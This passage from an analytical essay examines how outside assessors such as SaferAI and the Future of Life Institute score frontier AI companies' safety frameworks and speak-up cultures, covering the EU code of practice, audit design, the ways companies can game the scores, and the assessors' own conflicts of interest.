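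- Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
- Incentives and sufficient independence discourage the staff who assess these risks from taking excessive ones.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
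- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
- The company reminds staff every year of its policy on protecting whistleblowers and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true.

This is a better list than SaferAI's three criteria because several items describe results. The fourth, for example, requires a survey to find that people are comfortable speaking up. But these are only examples, and the list ends with "and/or", so a signatory may choose which of them to rely on. The binding part is the promise to promote a healthy culture and take appropriate measures. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had broken this promise unless the company did nothing or plainly punished a whistleblower.

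Signatories must also give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can therefore ask questions that the public can't. For example, if a company said that its staff were comfortable raising concerns, the Office could ask how the company knew. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the measure on culture.

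### What an audit would have to cover

The index's reviewers want outside audits of companies' safety practices, and the Future of Life Institute points to an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires independent audits. How much an audit reveals about culture depends on what it covers. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored calls for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". NASA might have passed such a review before the Challenger launch, since its staff had followed the procedure and collected the signatures.

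In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, and a large group of co-authors argued that audits of frontier developers should rely on confidential access. They said audits should cover internal use of models, security and how the company makes safety decisions, as well as released products. To examine those decisions, an auditor could choose several recent launches, read what staff wrote at the time, and interview the people who had doubts. This would be much closer to a nuclear assessment than checking paperwork would. SaferAI's researchers also suggest using case studies and interviews to find out whether companies keep the commitments in their frameworks.

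Auditors would need protection from the companies they audit, but none of the twelve frameworks promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators write, and all twelve scored 0% on that criterion. METR's later terms at Anthropic rule out a veto, which is better protection than any of those frameworks offered.

### How companies could game the scores

A company can quickly improve its tone score by adding a few serious sentences to its framework. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that public scoring may encourage companies to make commitments mainly for their reputation. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. The researchers suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

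Assessors give higher scores for precise thresholds, but the law discourages companies from setting them because a regulator could enforce them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's draft of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. It also replaced "would" with "may" in many places. xAI lost marks for several of these changes but still scored 50% for tone. For risk treatment, which covers actual safeguards, it scored 5%, the lowest of the twelve companies. A company that wanted to look serious without binding itself would write much the same document, though xAI may have had other reasons for the changes.

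The index is harder to manipulate because the panel also considers press reports and past conduct. But the institute can't check most of what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful. The index may also lower the scores of more open companies, because the panel has more to mark down when former employees talk freely about how a company treated them than when they keep quiet.

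### The assessors' own commitments

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the risks it grades companies on. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. One of the index's information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed this statement. A company that disagrees with the ban can therefore lose credit for openness, even if it has explained its reasons in detail. The indicator measures agreement with the institute rather than safety, though its effect on the overall score is small.

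The institute says that it chose panel members without conflicts of interest. One of them, Stuart Russell, was also Elon Musk's expert witness in the lawsuit against OpenAI, and the panel graded both OpenAI and Musk's xAI. There is no sign that his role in the lawsuit helped xAI, which failed, and not every member graded every area. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether or how he graded either company. The institute could easily have excluded him from grading those two companies, and if it did, it could have said so.

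SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework and then scored that framework. G42 came third of the twelve companies, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and got 90% for speak-up culture. SaferAI disclosed its role and published the reasoning behind every score, so readers can judge the result. Advisers who know the criteria will naturally write a document that meets them, so the high score could be fair and still be weak evidence of G42's culture.

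The two assessments are also not fully independent. The index's own panel grades safety frameworks, but the index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence to do so. Agreement between the two on safety frameworks is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had worked separately.

### What the companies object to

In 2025, Google DeepMind complained that its safety work went well beyond what the institute had captured in an earlier edition of the index. This is surely true, as it would be of any company that an outsider tries to assess. But a company with this complaint can publish more or let an assessor see its unpublished work in confidence.

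A more substantial objection is that the scores reward rigid promises in a field where people are still learning. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, Holden Karnofsky, who works there, argued that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. If a policy requires all work to stop after a certain test result, staff have a reason to interpret the result generously. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

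SaferAI's researchers accept part of this. They say that flexible language may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but that it makes the framework much less useful to outsiders who want to hold the company to its commitments. In return for this flexibility, a company could record each time it departs from its usual standard and let an outside assessor read the reasons.
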